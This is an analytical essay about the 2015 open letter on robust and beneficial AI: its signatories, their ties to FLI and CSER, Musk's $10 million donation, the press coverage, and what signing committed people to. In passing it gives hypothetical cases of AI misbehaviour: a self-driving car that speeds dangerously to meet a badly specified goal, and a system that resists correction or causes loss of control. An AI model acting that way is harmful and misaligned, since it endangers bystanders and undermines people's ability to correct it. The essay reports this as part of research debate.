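The board may not have met when its future members signed the letter. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cites a Guardian report that the board first convened in early 2016, a year after the letter and two years after the sale. In October 2017 DeepMind also opened a separate ethics research unit, which was easy to confuse with the board. Who sat on the board and what it discussed were still secret.

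DeepMind's managers later asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-off or a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Alphabet had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Under the new arrangement, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If this was the board Hodson described, the founders had lost much of the control they bargained for. If it was a new board, it is unclear what happened to the original.

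The dispute came up again in 2026 over military work. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a blog post, criticises Google for agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. It says the deal breaches the conditions on which Hassabis sold the company.

The three founders' signatures are some of the least surprising on the list. They had already asked Google for much more than the signatories ask of anyone in the letter, when they risked losing a sale worth several hundred million dollars. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral dissertation, years before Musk or Hawking spoke about them. Publicity can hardly have been the purpose of the review contract, since the founders negotiated it in private and it stayed out of the press for five years. That counts against the suspicion that they signed the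 letter for the company's image, though Hodson does describe DeepMind as very good at publicity.

### Whether any organisation endorsed the letter

The two published lists contain only people, not companies, universities or learned societies, and no signer's description includes a phrase such as "on behalf of". In FLI's announcement, Galef wrote that top researchers "from industry and academia" had signed, and made no claim about their employers.

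Press reports slightly blurred the distinction between companies and their employees. Statt wrote in CNET that the signers included experts at some of technology's biggest corporations, and named IBM's Watson team and Microsoft Research. IndustryWeek's *Scientists Urge Artificial Intelligence Safety Focus* mentioned top minds from Harvard, Oxford and other universities, and from "companies like Google, Microsoft and IBM". Both descriptions are accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that Google and IBM had taken a position on AI safety, rather than two people at IBM.

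As with companies, a researcher's signature did not mean that their university endorsed the letter. The University of Washington published a news item about Calo's and Weld's signatures but did not add its own support.

The AAAI came closer to endorsing the letter, since its president, Dietterich, was second on the list of signatories and its magazine printed the text. But the magazine ran it as a letter to the editor from Russell and colleagues, which does not imply agreement. There is also no sign that Dietterich asked the AAAI's council or members to vote on the text before he signed. His title identified him and no doubt impressed some readers, but the society itself had made no decision about the letter.

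Only the groups behind the conference gave the letter anything like institutional support. FLI organised the letter, and CSER, which had helped to pay for the meeting, published the full text on its website. But even CSER listed its founders and advisers as signers, not itself.

Asking individuals was more practical than asking companies. FLI released the letter six days after the conference, and a company the size of Google or Microsoft would have had trouble getting its lawyers to approve a public statement in that time. A researcher could read four mild paragraphs and agree immediately. But a signature committed nobody's budget. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, is on neither list, and the signatures of 15 employees did not oblige Google to spend anything on safety research. They don't even show that Google's management approved of the letter, since the employees may not have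 asked.

DeepMind is the hardest case because its founders all signed and also ran the company. DeepMind could loosely be said to have supported the letter, but it was a subsidiary by then, and the later dispute over its independence showed that its parent company's views were separate. Huang's signature is similar. He could have spoken for Nvidia, but he signed as an individual, with "NVIDIA CEO" after his name.

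### Researchers missing from the published lists

Three well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Richard Sutton and Rodney Brooks, are on neither of the two short lists. They may still have signed, because those lists leave out nearly all of the signers. Anyone who signed through the public form after the first rush could easily be on FLI's full list but on neither of the short ones.

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He may well have signed, since he spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, where nearly everyone reportedly did. His talk, as Slate Star Codex described it, did not conflict with the letter. He told the audience there was a significant chance of human-level AI within their lifetimes. He expected such machines to be outside human control and wanted social,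 legal and political arrangements to make sure that things worked out well.

Ng is more likely to have been a sceptic. He had taught at Stanford and helped to create Google's deep-learning group, and by 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu. That September he gave Fortune an interview, published as Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*. He had also sat on the AAAI panel and gone to the Asilomar meeting, so he knew the arguments well. But the letter never mentions computers taking over, so people who doubted that they would, as Ng and Selman both did, could still sign it.

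The usual evidence for Brooks's position is his November 2014 essay, in which he called AI a tool and dismissed the alarm. The essay appeared two months before the letter, so it cannot have been a reply. Euronews (2015) used it in July 2015 to suggest that Brooks would not support FLI's next letter, against autonomous weapons. Brooks made his general opinion of AI danger clear enough in the essay, but he gave no opinion on either letter.

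The short lists are a poor guide, as the case of Barbara Grosz of Harvard shows. She was a former president of AAAI and, like Ng, served on its panel, but she is missing from both lists for the January letter. A general reluctance to sign FLI letters doesn't explain her absence, because Stop Killer Robots (2015) names her first among the notable signers of the weapons letter, whose signers asked for an actual ban.

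Scott Alexander wrote his Slate Star Codex post because he was annoyed by articles claiming that real AI researchers did not worry about superintelligence. As counterexamples, he listed prestigious researchers who had made several strong public statements about extreme risk or a fairly near singularity. He found ten, not counting Turing and Good, who were dead. Five are on the printed list: Russell, Legg, Davison, Murray Shanahan and Steve Omohundro. The other five are Sutton, Hans Moravec, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI group on loss of control and had reportedly called machines that design better machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

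Five of the ten people Alexander chose are missing from the list of signatories, while LeCun is 11th on it. Alexander names LeCun and Ng as the sceptics journalists always quoted. He chose the ten to make a point, so they are hardly a fair sample.

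## Famous scientists, entrepreneurs and existential-risk researchers who signed

Most of the well-known signers from outside AI already had a connection to the letter's organisers. They sat on the organisers' advisory boards, had founded or funded the organisations behind the conference, or had attended it.

### Scientists known for other work

Four scientists on the printed list were eminent in fields other than AI: Hawking; Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force; and George Church, a geneticist at Harvard and MIT. None of the four is listed among the attendees in Puerto Rico.

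Hawking, Rees and Church were on FLI's scientific advisory board when the letter came out, according to Gizmodo, which also lists Musk and Bostrom as members. Wilczek appears in a later list of members in Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, but he may not have joined by January 2015. He and Church had both spoken at FLI's launch event in May 2014.

CSER had recruited some of the same people. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) describes how it began. In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn and asked what he did these days. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. Price was startled to hear this from someone so successful in the computer industry. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had long been interested in threats to humanity's future, and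 the three agreed to set up a centre. All three signed the 2015 letter. When The Independent reported on the new centre, it named Hawking and Church as members of the centre's group of scholars.

Price told Hebden that CSER had deliberately chosen very well-respected people for its board of advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". Several of them also signed the letter, and their names very likely helped it in the same way, since even people who had never heard of existential risk had heard of Hawking.

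Hawking had already written about the subject with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, in an article published in the spring of 2014. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted at the time that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to CSER. Near its end, the article named four organisations: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and FLI. All four men signed the letter eight months later, as did people from all four organisations. By signing, Hawking and Wilczek agreed to a milder version of what they had already said in public.

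### Entrepreneurs and investors

Musk advised both FLI and CSER and spoke at the conference. JB Straubel, a co-founder of Tesla, also attended and signed. Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, and Aaron VanDevender signed from Founders Fund, the investment firm Nosek launched after PayPal. Scott Phoenix of Vicarious had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak is the exception. He did not attend the conference and does not seem to have held a post with any of the organisers. It is unclear how he came to sign.

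Tallinn had more connections than anyone. He had co-founded both FLI and CSER, and CSER (2015) credited him with funding the conference. According to FLI's attendee biographies, he also gave money to FHI and MIRI, so he had supported all four organisations named in the 2014 article. The printed list describes him only as a co-founder of Skype, CSER and FLI. The field was so small that one donor paid for much of its work, but this is no reason to doubt the sincerity of the people in it. Tallinn had been making the argument to strangers in taxis years before the letter.

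### The existential-risk organisations

Five signers on the printed list came from MIRI, a Berkeley non-profit formerly known as the Singularity Institute: Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace. Yudkowsky had helped found MIRI and develop the idea of "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals remain compatible with human interests. Soares studied how to design a system that would let people correct it. Fallenstein worked on mathematical problems that arise when an AI reasons about future versions of itself. Before rewriting its own code, a system would need some way to establish that its successor will still pursue the right goals. Grace collected historical evidence, including rates of progress in algorithms and how people had responded to earlier technological threats.

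Seven people signed from the Future of Humanity Institute, including Nick Bostrom. Daniel Dewey, a research fellow there who worked on machine superintelligence, co-wrote the research priorities document. Others had broader interests. Anders Sandberg studied human enhancement and how to emulate brains on computers, while Toby Ord worked on population ethics, the study of how to judge decisions that change how many people will ever live.

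The existential-risk researchers already worked on the subject, so their signatures revealed little about their opinions. If anything, they were the ones who compromised. Yudkowsky, who would later demand far stronger measures, signed a text mild enough for a sceptic such as Selman. In return, their names appeared beside those of the heads of the field's learned societies. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI risk, noted a similar mixture of famous and familiar names at the conference and described it as a welcome sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream".

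### The students

Five graduate students on the printed list had also attended the Puerto Rico conference: Paul Christiano and Nick Hay of Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Owain Evans of MIT and Viktoriya Krakovna of Harvard. Hay was Russell's student. Christiano had won best-paper awards in theoretical computer science and wrote a blog about AI and philanthropy. Steinhardt worked on machine learning. Evans was in MIT's department of linguistics and philosophy but worked with a group building software for reasoning about probabilities.

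Few readers in 2015 would have recognised Christiano, Steinhardt, Evans or Krakovna, except perhaps Krakovna, who had co-founded FLI. Christiano later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots to behave as people want. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, Evans studied truthfulness and misbehaviour in language models, and Krakovna joined DeepMind. Unlike Hawking, Rees or Wozniak, they were able to do the research that the signers had called for, and they went on to do a good deal of it.

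### Economists, lawyers and philosophers

The organisers had also invited economists, lawyers and philosophers to Puerto Rico. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist who had co-written a bestseller about automation, was on the conference's scientific committee. Ryan Calo studied the law of drones, driverless cars and privacy. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had co-written a book on teaching robots right from wrong. A joke in the conference programme helps explain why a lawyer might sign. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, the organisers wrote, manufacturers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes.

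### How many signers had ties to the organisers

The table counts people on the printed list who held a post at FLI or CSER, advised either of them, or worked at FHI or MIRI. Each person is counted once, in the first row that fits, so Bostrom is among the advisers.

| Connection | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and members of FLI | 7 | Tegmark, Tallinn, Krakovna, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Kramár, Mallah |
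| Other founders and the director of CSER | 3 | Rees, Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Advisers to FLI, CSER or both | 9 | Hawking, Musk, Church, Bostrom, Russell, Rossi, Wilczek, Boden, Shanahan |
| Other FHI staff | 6 | Sandberg, Dewey, Armstrong, Ord, Snyder-Beattie, Tilli |
| MIRI staff and a former president | 6 | Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Grace, Fallenstein, Soares, Vassar |

That makes 31 of the 112, with 19 holding a post at FLI or CSER and 12 more coming from the other two organisations. The total depends slightly on two judgement calls, since Wilczek may have joined FLI's board later and Michael Vassar had already left MIRI. Four of the 31 (Russell, Rossi, Boden and Shanahan) were established AI or cognitive science researchers whom the organisers had recruited as advisers, so a tie to FLI or CSER did not mean that someone was an outsider to the field.

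Attending the conference was a looser but much more common tie to the organisers. Sixty-seven of the 112 appear in the Future of Life Institute's biographies of attendees or in its group photograph. Another five held one of the posts in the table but did not attend, and Eric Horvitz and Peter Norvig helped plan the meeting, though neither appears among the attendees. In all, 74 of the 112, about two-thirds, had some visible connection to the organisers.

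The other 38 had none, and nearly all of them, including LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni, worked in AI or computing. Wozniak is the only celebrity among them from outside AI. FLI's letter therefore spread beyond its organisers' circle mainly among AI researchers. Hawking and Musk were much better known than Hinton, but their signatures are weaker evidence of wider support because both men were already advising FLI when it asked them to sign.

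### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, FLI announced that Musk would donate $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Musk said he was committing the money because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety was important and "I agree with them" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

This account put the researchers first and Musk second, which suited FLI, but it is probably incomplete. According to a SuperSummary study guide to a later book by Tegmark, Tegmark recalls the announcement of the donation as the climax of the Puerto Rico conference. If so, Musk had decided to donate before the letter became public and before most of its signers had seen it. The researchers he met there may still have swayed him, but he hardly needed persuading, since he had been calling AI an existential threat since at least the previous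 October.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) presented these remarks as Musk's reason for signing, but in FLI's announcement they explain the donation. This small difference matters to anyone using the quotation as evidence of what his signature meant.

FLI's first grant competition used about $6 million of Musk's donation, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that shared staff with the charity evaluator GiveWell, followed the competition closely and added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 applicants entered and 37 projects won. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) put the total awarded at $7 million. FLI had said that the donation would also pay for meetings and outreach.

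Musk's conditions required FLI to pay out $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. Every shorter project used part of the early budget and left money in the final year that no other winner could take. Open Philanthropy's contribution avoided this problem and also led many applicants to lengthen their projects.

The projects were more varied than Musk's warnings might suggest. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant to get AI systems to explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford received one to study AI's economic effects. Heather Roff, a signer who had spoken about autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico, received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over them, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Three projects were about machines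 that learn what people want by watching what they do. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down the goal in advance, as the designers of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner did incorrectly.

Signers did well in the competition. Open Philanthropy's account names nine project leaders, six of whom are on the printed list: Russell, Dietterich, Roff, Fallenstein, Evans and Christiano. Open Philanthropy chose the nine as examples, so they may not be typical of all 37 project leaders. The largest award in the account, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER, which is probably the same money.

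The people awarding the grants knew many of the applicants. Dewey of FHI helped administer the competition, and five applicants had worked at or been associated with FHI. MIRI submitted two proposals. Muehlhauser had by then left MIRI for GiveWell, and Soares, his successor, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this itself. It thought the review panel had judged proposals on quality, without undue preference for either mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers. An outsider's opinion would carry more weight, though in 2015 it might have been hard to find an outsider who knew the subject.

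Open Philanthropy also complained that FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because so little money was not worth the trouble. It also found deep learning somewhat under-represented among the first-round winners. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whose signatures had given the letter some of its authority, all worked in that field.

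### How the famous names changed the letter's reception

The number of signers rose from a little over 150 on 12 January to more than 4,000 on 18 January, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Within a week of its release, the letter had more than a third of its final total. News of Musk's donation came in the middle of that week, but stories about the letter were also still appearing, so it is impossible to say how many people signed because of the donation. A four-paragraph text about research priorities would probably have attracted far fewer signers without Hawking and Musk.

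The attention also risked giving readers the wrong impression of the letter. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* put Hawking in the headline and Musk in the line below it, then mentioned "dozens of scientists, professors and experts" who had also signed. A reader could easily have concluded that the letter was Hawking's and that the experts were supporting him. FLI's own headline had been "AI Leaders Sign Open Letter". The Register did notice that the text was much more upbeat than Hawking's and Musk's own warnings, but its reporter had to quote those warnings to make the point, so they still appeared in the story.

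Musk's donation made the letter harder to present as a calm statement by researchers. On 16 January, The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) called the donation an attempt to save the world, "or so he thinks", and predicted that the money would go to "like-minded researchers". Musk did not discourage this coverage, joking in a tweet about the donation, quoted by Business Insider, that it was "all fun & games until someone loses an I". The Popular Science writer who had called the letter bloodless now admitted to having either underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence or underestimated how panicked Musk was, and complained that someone who was not an AI researcher had given journalists another bombshell quotation. Scholars later made similar criticisms of celebrity warnings about AI.

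Those two explanations lead to different readings of the letter. If FLI had always cared most about superintelligence, the reporters who wrote frightening headlines were partly right. If only Musk was alarmed, his money changed what people thought the other signers meant. There is some truth in both explanations. FLI existed to reduce existential risk, as did several of the organisations whose staff signed. But most of the AI researchers who signed had not agreed to anything about extinction, and Musk's later donation did not change that.

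Some signers were unhappy with the press coverage. Popular Science reported that Krakovna was alarmed by its almost exclusive focus on superintelligence. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who is 20th on the printed list, tried to correct the impression in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015). He described the letter as the work of top AI researchers, naming Hawking and Musk in brackets, and said he had signed early but disagreed with both men about the danger. He thought AI that could threaten society's future was probably still some way off, and that climate change and the financial crisis were more urgent. Walsh noted that researchers had spent the past 30 or 40 years predicting that such machines were 30 or 40 years away, and admitted that his own forecast was the same.

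## What the wording committed a signer to, and what signers said in 2015 and 2016

Walsh could sign the letter and still disagree with Hawking and Musk because the text contains no claim about how dangerous AI is. Eleven of its fifteen sentences describe AI, its history or the research the signers have in mind, and the other four call for research.

### What the signers asserted and recommended

The letter's first paragraph is a brief history that few AI researchers would dispute. It loosely defines intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. A machine could have that ability without being conscious or wanting anything, so signers did not have to believe in conscious machines.

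In the second paragraph, the signers assert a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its effect on society will probably grow. "Steadily" could describe fast or slow progress. Galef's announcement for FLI changed it to "rapid progress". But in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (*Communications of the ACM*, October 2015), Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, second and third on the list of signers, described "slow, yet steady progress" on separate abilities such as vision and planning, and "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence.

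The signers are much more specific about benefits than about harms. They mention an end to disease and poverty, but give no example of a "pitfall".

The most debatable claim is in the third paragraph, where the signers state that AI research has so far dealt largely with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A better route-planning method, for example, helps an ambulance and a getaway car equally, and its inventor need not ask who will use it. The signers want researchers to study how AI can benefit society as well as how to make it more capable, and they call this a significant expansion of the field. Anyone who thought customers or politicians should decide what AI is used for had a reason not to sign.

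In the letter's recommendation, the only explanation of "robust and beneficial" is that AI systems must do "what we want them to do", and the signers do not explain who "we" are. A weapon that finds its own target may do exactly what its owner wants and still harm the people near the target. Russell and Walsh were campaigning against such weapons by July, but signing the letter in January did not commit anyone to supporting a ban.

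The letter's final sentence, with its claim that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", may have been the hardest for a sceptic to accept. Someone could worry a great deal about advanced AI and still think it was too early to do useful work on the problem.

### What the text leaves out

The letter contains no probability of a disaster and no date for human-level AI. It does not mention superintelligence or use the word "safety", although FLI calls the meeting that produced it an AI safety conference. The signers do not ask for a pause, a law or a regulator, and they do not name a government or company that should pay for the research or specify a sum of money. They also do not promise to do anything themselves, such as work on the problem or stop working on something else.

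Some reporters still described the letter as a pledge. The BBC's headline on 12 January was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", which Popular Science called a falsehood. Statt wrote in CNET that the letter "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress" so that AI does not grow beyond human control. The word "control" appears in the text only in "control theory", the branch of engineering that covers systems such as thermostats and autopilots. The signers want more of one kind of research and don't ask for cuts to any other.

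Signers could exaggerate the letter too. In Slate, Tilli summarised it as three claims, among them that researchers aim to build systems that work "at (or above) human level", that AI is advancing "very quickly" and that it could be "extremely damaging". None of these phrases is in the letter. Her summary was probably a fair account of what people at the Future of Humanity Institute believed, but Slate readers might have thought that 6,000 people had agreed to it.

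Both founders of the start-up Vicarious signed the letter, but signing didn't commit them to do anything to guard against superintelligence. A Popular Science writer asked one of them, Scott Phoenix, how much time and money the company spent on this, and concluded from his answer that it was doing nothing (*Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, 2015).

### Whether signers endorsed the attached document

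The research priorities document discusses superintelligence, so it matters whether signing the letter also meant endorsing the document. In the letter's only sentence about the document, the signers say that it "gives many examples" of research that could help society benefit from AI. To agree with that, a person had to think that many of the suggestions were useful, but not that all of them were or that the document described the dangers correctly.

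The way the two texts appeared supports this narrow reading. In *AI Magazine*, the names of the early signers follow the letter by Russell and colleagues. The document appears about a hundred pages later and lists only Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark as authors. It also seems to have changed after people began signing. One version is dated 23 January 2015, but more than 4,000 people had signed by 18 January. Those signers may have seen a draft that differed only slightly, but they cannot have approved wording that was not yet finished.

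A signer could easily accept some of the document and doubt the rest. Russell and colleagues divide the technical research into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means checking that engineers built the system according to its specification, and validity means checking that the specification was right. The dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner would pass the first check but fail the second. Security means protecting the system from attackers, and control means that people can still correct a system they have built wrongly. Software engineers had worried about the first three for decades. Control includes the problem of a machine that resists correction, and here Russell and colleagues quote Horvitz's question about whether people "could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences.

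However, the letter's title is *Research Priorities*, and a reader could reasonably assume that the signers had agreed on a list of priorities. The text uses the weaker word "examples". The organisers probably needed it, since hundreds of researchers from different parts of AI would not have agreed on an order of importance.

### Signers who played down superintelligence

Most signers never publicly explained their signatures. Those who did were mainly people journalists had telephoned, and they tended to talk about AI risk in general rather than the letter, so what signing meant to them often has to be inferred.

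In the week the letter came out, Selman told Popular Science that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". His example of a problem was a mortgage company whose software digs so far into an applicant's data that it violates their privacy and perhaps breaks the law. Such systems are given fairly general goals, and he thought it reasonable to study how to stop them from reaching those goals in ways nobody had anticipated. He told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that he wanted the letter to make AI developers pay more attention to safety and to inform the public and policymakers without alarming them.

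He doubted an intelligence explosion for technical reasons. He thought that newcomers confused what a computer could do in principle with what it could do in practice, and that they assumed more resources would bring a sudden leap in ability. Many problems in AI get exponentially harder as they grow. For example, a program with 30 yes-or-no choices to settle has about a billion combinations to consider, and each further choice doubles the number. If it has to try every combination, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. A machine would face the same obstacle each time it redesigned itself.

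Dietterich and Horvitz similarly wrote in October that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. This is a good argument against unlimited self-improvement, but a weaker one against a dangerous amount of it. Programs often avoid trying every combination by accepting an answer that is good enough, and people can do a lot of damage despite facing the same limits. Dietterich and Horvitz also allowed that self-design might produce "significant jumps in competencies".

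Selman thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem, much as a theoretical physicist might calculate the effects of some cosmic disaster. He therefore disagreed with the most worried signers partly about how many people should do this work, a number the letter does not specify.

Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, told New Scientist on 14 January that it was "very important that everybody knows" that AI researchers were thinking seriously about these concerns and about ethics. Her remark, like Krakovna's description of a responsible community, was as much about the profession's reputation as about machines.

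Yoshua Bengio and Dileep George, the other founder of Vicarious, were more annoyed than reassuring in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, an article in the March 2015 issue of Popular Science. George thought the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public, and that researchers had a duty to explain "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Bengio said people in his field worried about fear-mongering, which might put off students and investors. He was also afraid that "crazy people" who believed in an extreme danger to humanity could target researchers.

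The writer had approached both men by the end of January, when some of their answers appeared online. They may have given the interviews before they signed, and neither mentions the letter in the printed article. It would be wrong to quote Bengio's complaint about fear-mongering as his reason for signing, although a moderate letter from researchers was one possible response to it.

A year later Bengio sounded more open to the long-term question, though still unimpressed by current AI. In an interview with MIT Technology Review in early 2016, he said that researchers fight to make machines slightly more intelligent, "but they are still so stupid". But when asked whether it was still important to think now about AI's eventual consequences, he answered "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things", according to *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, a discussion on the LessWrong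 forum. A commenter there who claimed to be a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that he had "moved on this issue" after several conversations. This is hearsay, but it fits the difference between the two interviews.

In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted Oren Etzioni's view that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He had already made that argument in late 2014, before the letter existed, so the quotation does not show that he signed it and then turned against it. On 4 February 2015, Bass and Clark reported in Bloomberg's *Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So* that he believed one-sided coverage had "impugned" the field.

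Etzioni returned to the word in an Inverse article from some time after Musk's donation, where he complained that Musk invested heavily in AI while using "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". But he also spoke respectfully of Bostrom, who he said was building a serious research centre, and he thought that investigating the long-term question "has merit" on rational timescales. He objected most to talk of demons, and the letter was one he could sign because it discussed robust and beneficial AI without such language.

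Daniel Weld of the University of Washington still sorted the issues this way when he taught his students about AI safety in the autumn of 2016. The outline in his lecture slides, *Beneficial AI*, has the headings "Distractions" and "Important Concerns". The important concerns include unemployment, the difficulty of specifying what a system should do, and the need for AI that can explain itself. The slides on whether AI will destroy the world come straight after the outline, which suggests that they belong to the distractions. One of them misattributes Musk's line about summoning the demon to Bill Gates.

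### Signers who saw a remote risk worth preparing for

Yann LeCun supported precautions, though he had a reputation as the leading sceptic. Slate Star Codex quoted him in May 2015 as saying that even if an AI uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future", people needed to think about it, design precautions and establish guidelines. He compared this with the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that, as Bengio had written, there was "quite a bit of time".

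That last remark helps to date the quotation. In its late-January article on Gates, Popular Science prints a reply from LeCun and then introduces Bengio as the researcher LeCun had just mentioned. The quotation almost certainly comes from the same reply, so LeCun said this within weeks of the letter's release. He was asking for more than the letter, which does not call for guidelines.

By February 2016 he sounded more dismissive. In a Facebook post he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and at least several decades away. He argued that it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could switch off. He also joked that if someone did build a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only skill was destroying it.

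Luke Muehlhauser, a fellow signer who had run MIRI, answered LeCun in a blog post, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He agreed that the danger was probably decades away and said that people like himself and Bostrom had always said so. But he knew of nobody worried about malevolence, and he quoted Russell's mathematical version of the argument that a machine can do harm without it.

Suppose a system's goal depends on only some of the features of the world it can affect. If moving one of the other features to an extreme value would advance the goal even slightly, the system will do it. Dietterich and Horvitz used the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to get to the airport as quickly as possible. Because the goal depends only on travel time, the car might drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger pedestrians, even though nobody designed it to harm them.

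LeCun could reply that no competent engineer would sell such a car, and he would probably be right about cars, because everyone knows about pedestrians. The argument is stronger for a system that can affect thousands of things its designers never thought to list. Researchers' level of worry depended partly on whether they expected ordinary testing to find the omissions in time. Dietterich and Horvitz thought the airport problem was "not a new problem" and wanted AI systems to work out what people intend and to stop and ask when unsure. Russell thought a highly capable system could have "an irreversible impact on humanity", in which case finding the mistake afterwards would not help.

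Horvitz had explained his reasons for precaution long before 2015. Slate Star Codex quotes him telling National Public Radio (NPR) that the stakes were high enough to justify some effort "even if there was a low, small chance" of the more extreme scenarios. In the same broadcast, the reporter said that Horvitz doubted a virtual receptionist could lead to something that takes over the world, and that he compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747. The interview seems to come from a report on the singularity that arundelo linked to in the LessWrong post *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. The link contains the date 11 January 2011, exactly four years before the letter came out, so Horvitz was not commenting on the letter and did not get this opinion from FLI.

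His reasoning can be written as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the danger that research would remove and *c* the cost of the research. The research is worth paying for if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose that the research costs $10 million, the loss would be $100 trillion and research would remove a hundredth of the danger. The research is then worth paying for if the chance of disaster is more than 1 in 100,000. With these invented figures, someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 can support the same modest programme. The argument is weakest on *r*, because if nobody yet knows how to do useful research on the problem, *r* is zero and the size of the loss makes no difference. The signers' claim that concrete work can start today amounts to saying that *r* is more than zero.

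Horvitz appeared with Russell and Tegmark on the radio programme *Science Friday* on 10 April 2015. He played down his supposed quarrel with Gates, who had expressed concern about superintelligence in January. *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* (Galef, 2015) quotes Horvitz as saying that he and Gates had talked at length and agreed that "we shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner". Horvitz also said he was largely optimistic about what machine intelligence would do for people.

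He and Dietterich had set out their joint view two weeks after the letter's release, in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a guest post dated 26 January. They noted that "several luminaries" had been speaking about the threat of AI, said it was natural for new technologies to cause new anxieties, and wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction than to science fact. They left that last sentence out of the October article, where they asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence "or other pathways" could lead to even a temporary loss of control. They also said there that computer scientists must investigate such possibilities even if they judge the risks "to be very small and far in the future". They did not explain the change, which may have been partly a response to critics of the January text.

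Even in October they thought five other problems mattered more: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly specified instructions, awkward transfers of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Some airline accidents illustrated the fourth, because pilots had taken over from an autopilot without understanding what the aircraft was doing. They also described a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. An autonomous system with access to large weapons, financial markets or machines for making biologically active molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

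### Signers who were seriously worried

Russell held stronger views than the letter expressed. On his website, as Slate Star Codex quoted it in May 2015, he reasoned that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success would bring "huge risks and huge benefits", so people should ask what they can do now to improve the odds. He compared AI with nuclear fusion research, where containing the reaction is one of the main problems and nobody regards those who work on it as opponents of fusion. This was very close to the letter's idea that studying benefit and control expands AI research. But Russell wrote elsewhere that badly specified goals might lead to "species-ending problems" if machines became more capable than people, and the letter contains no such warning.

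Russell also said he was finding that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If he was right, some signers who kept quiet were more worried than they appeared. He named nobody, so the claim is impossible to check.

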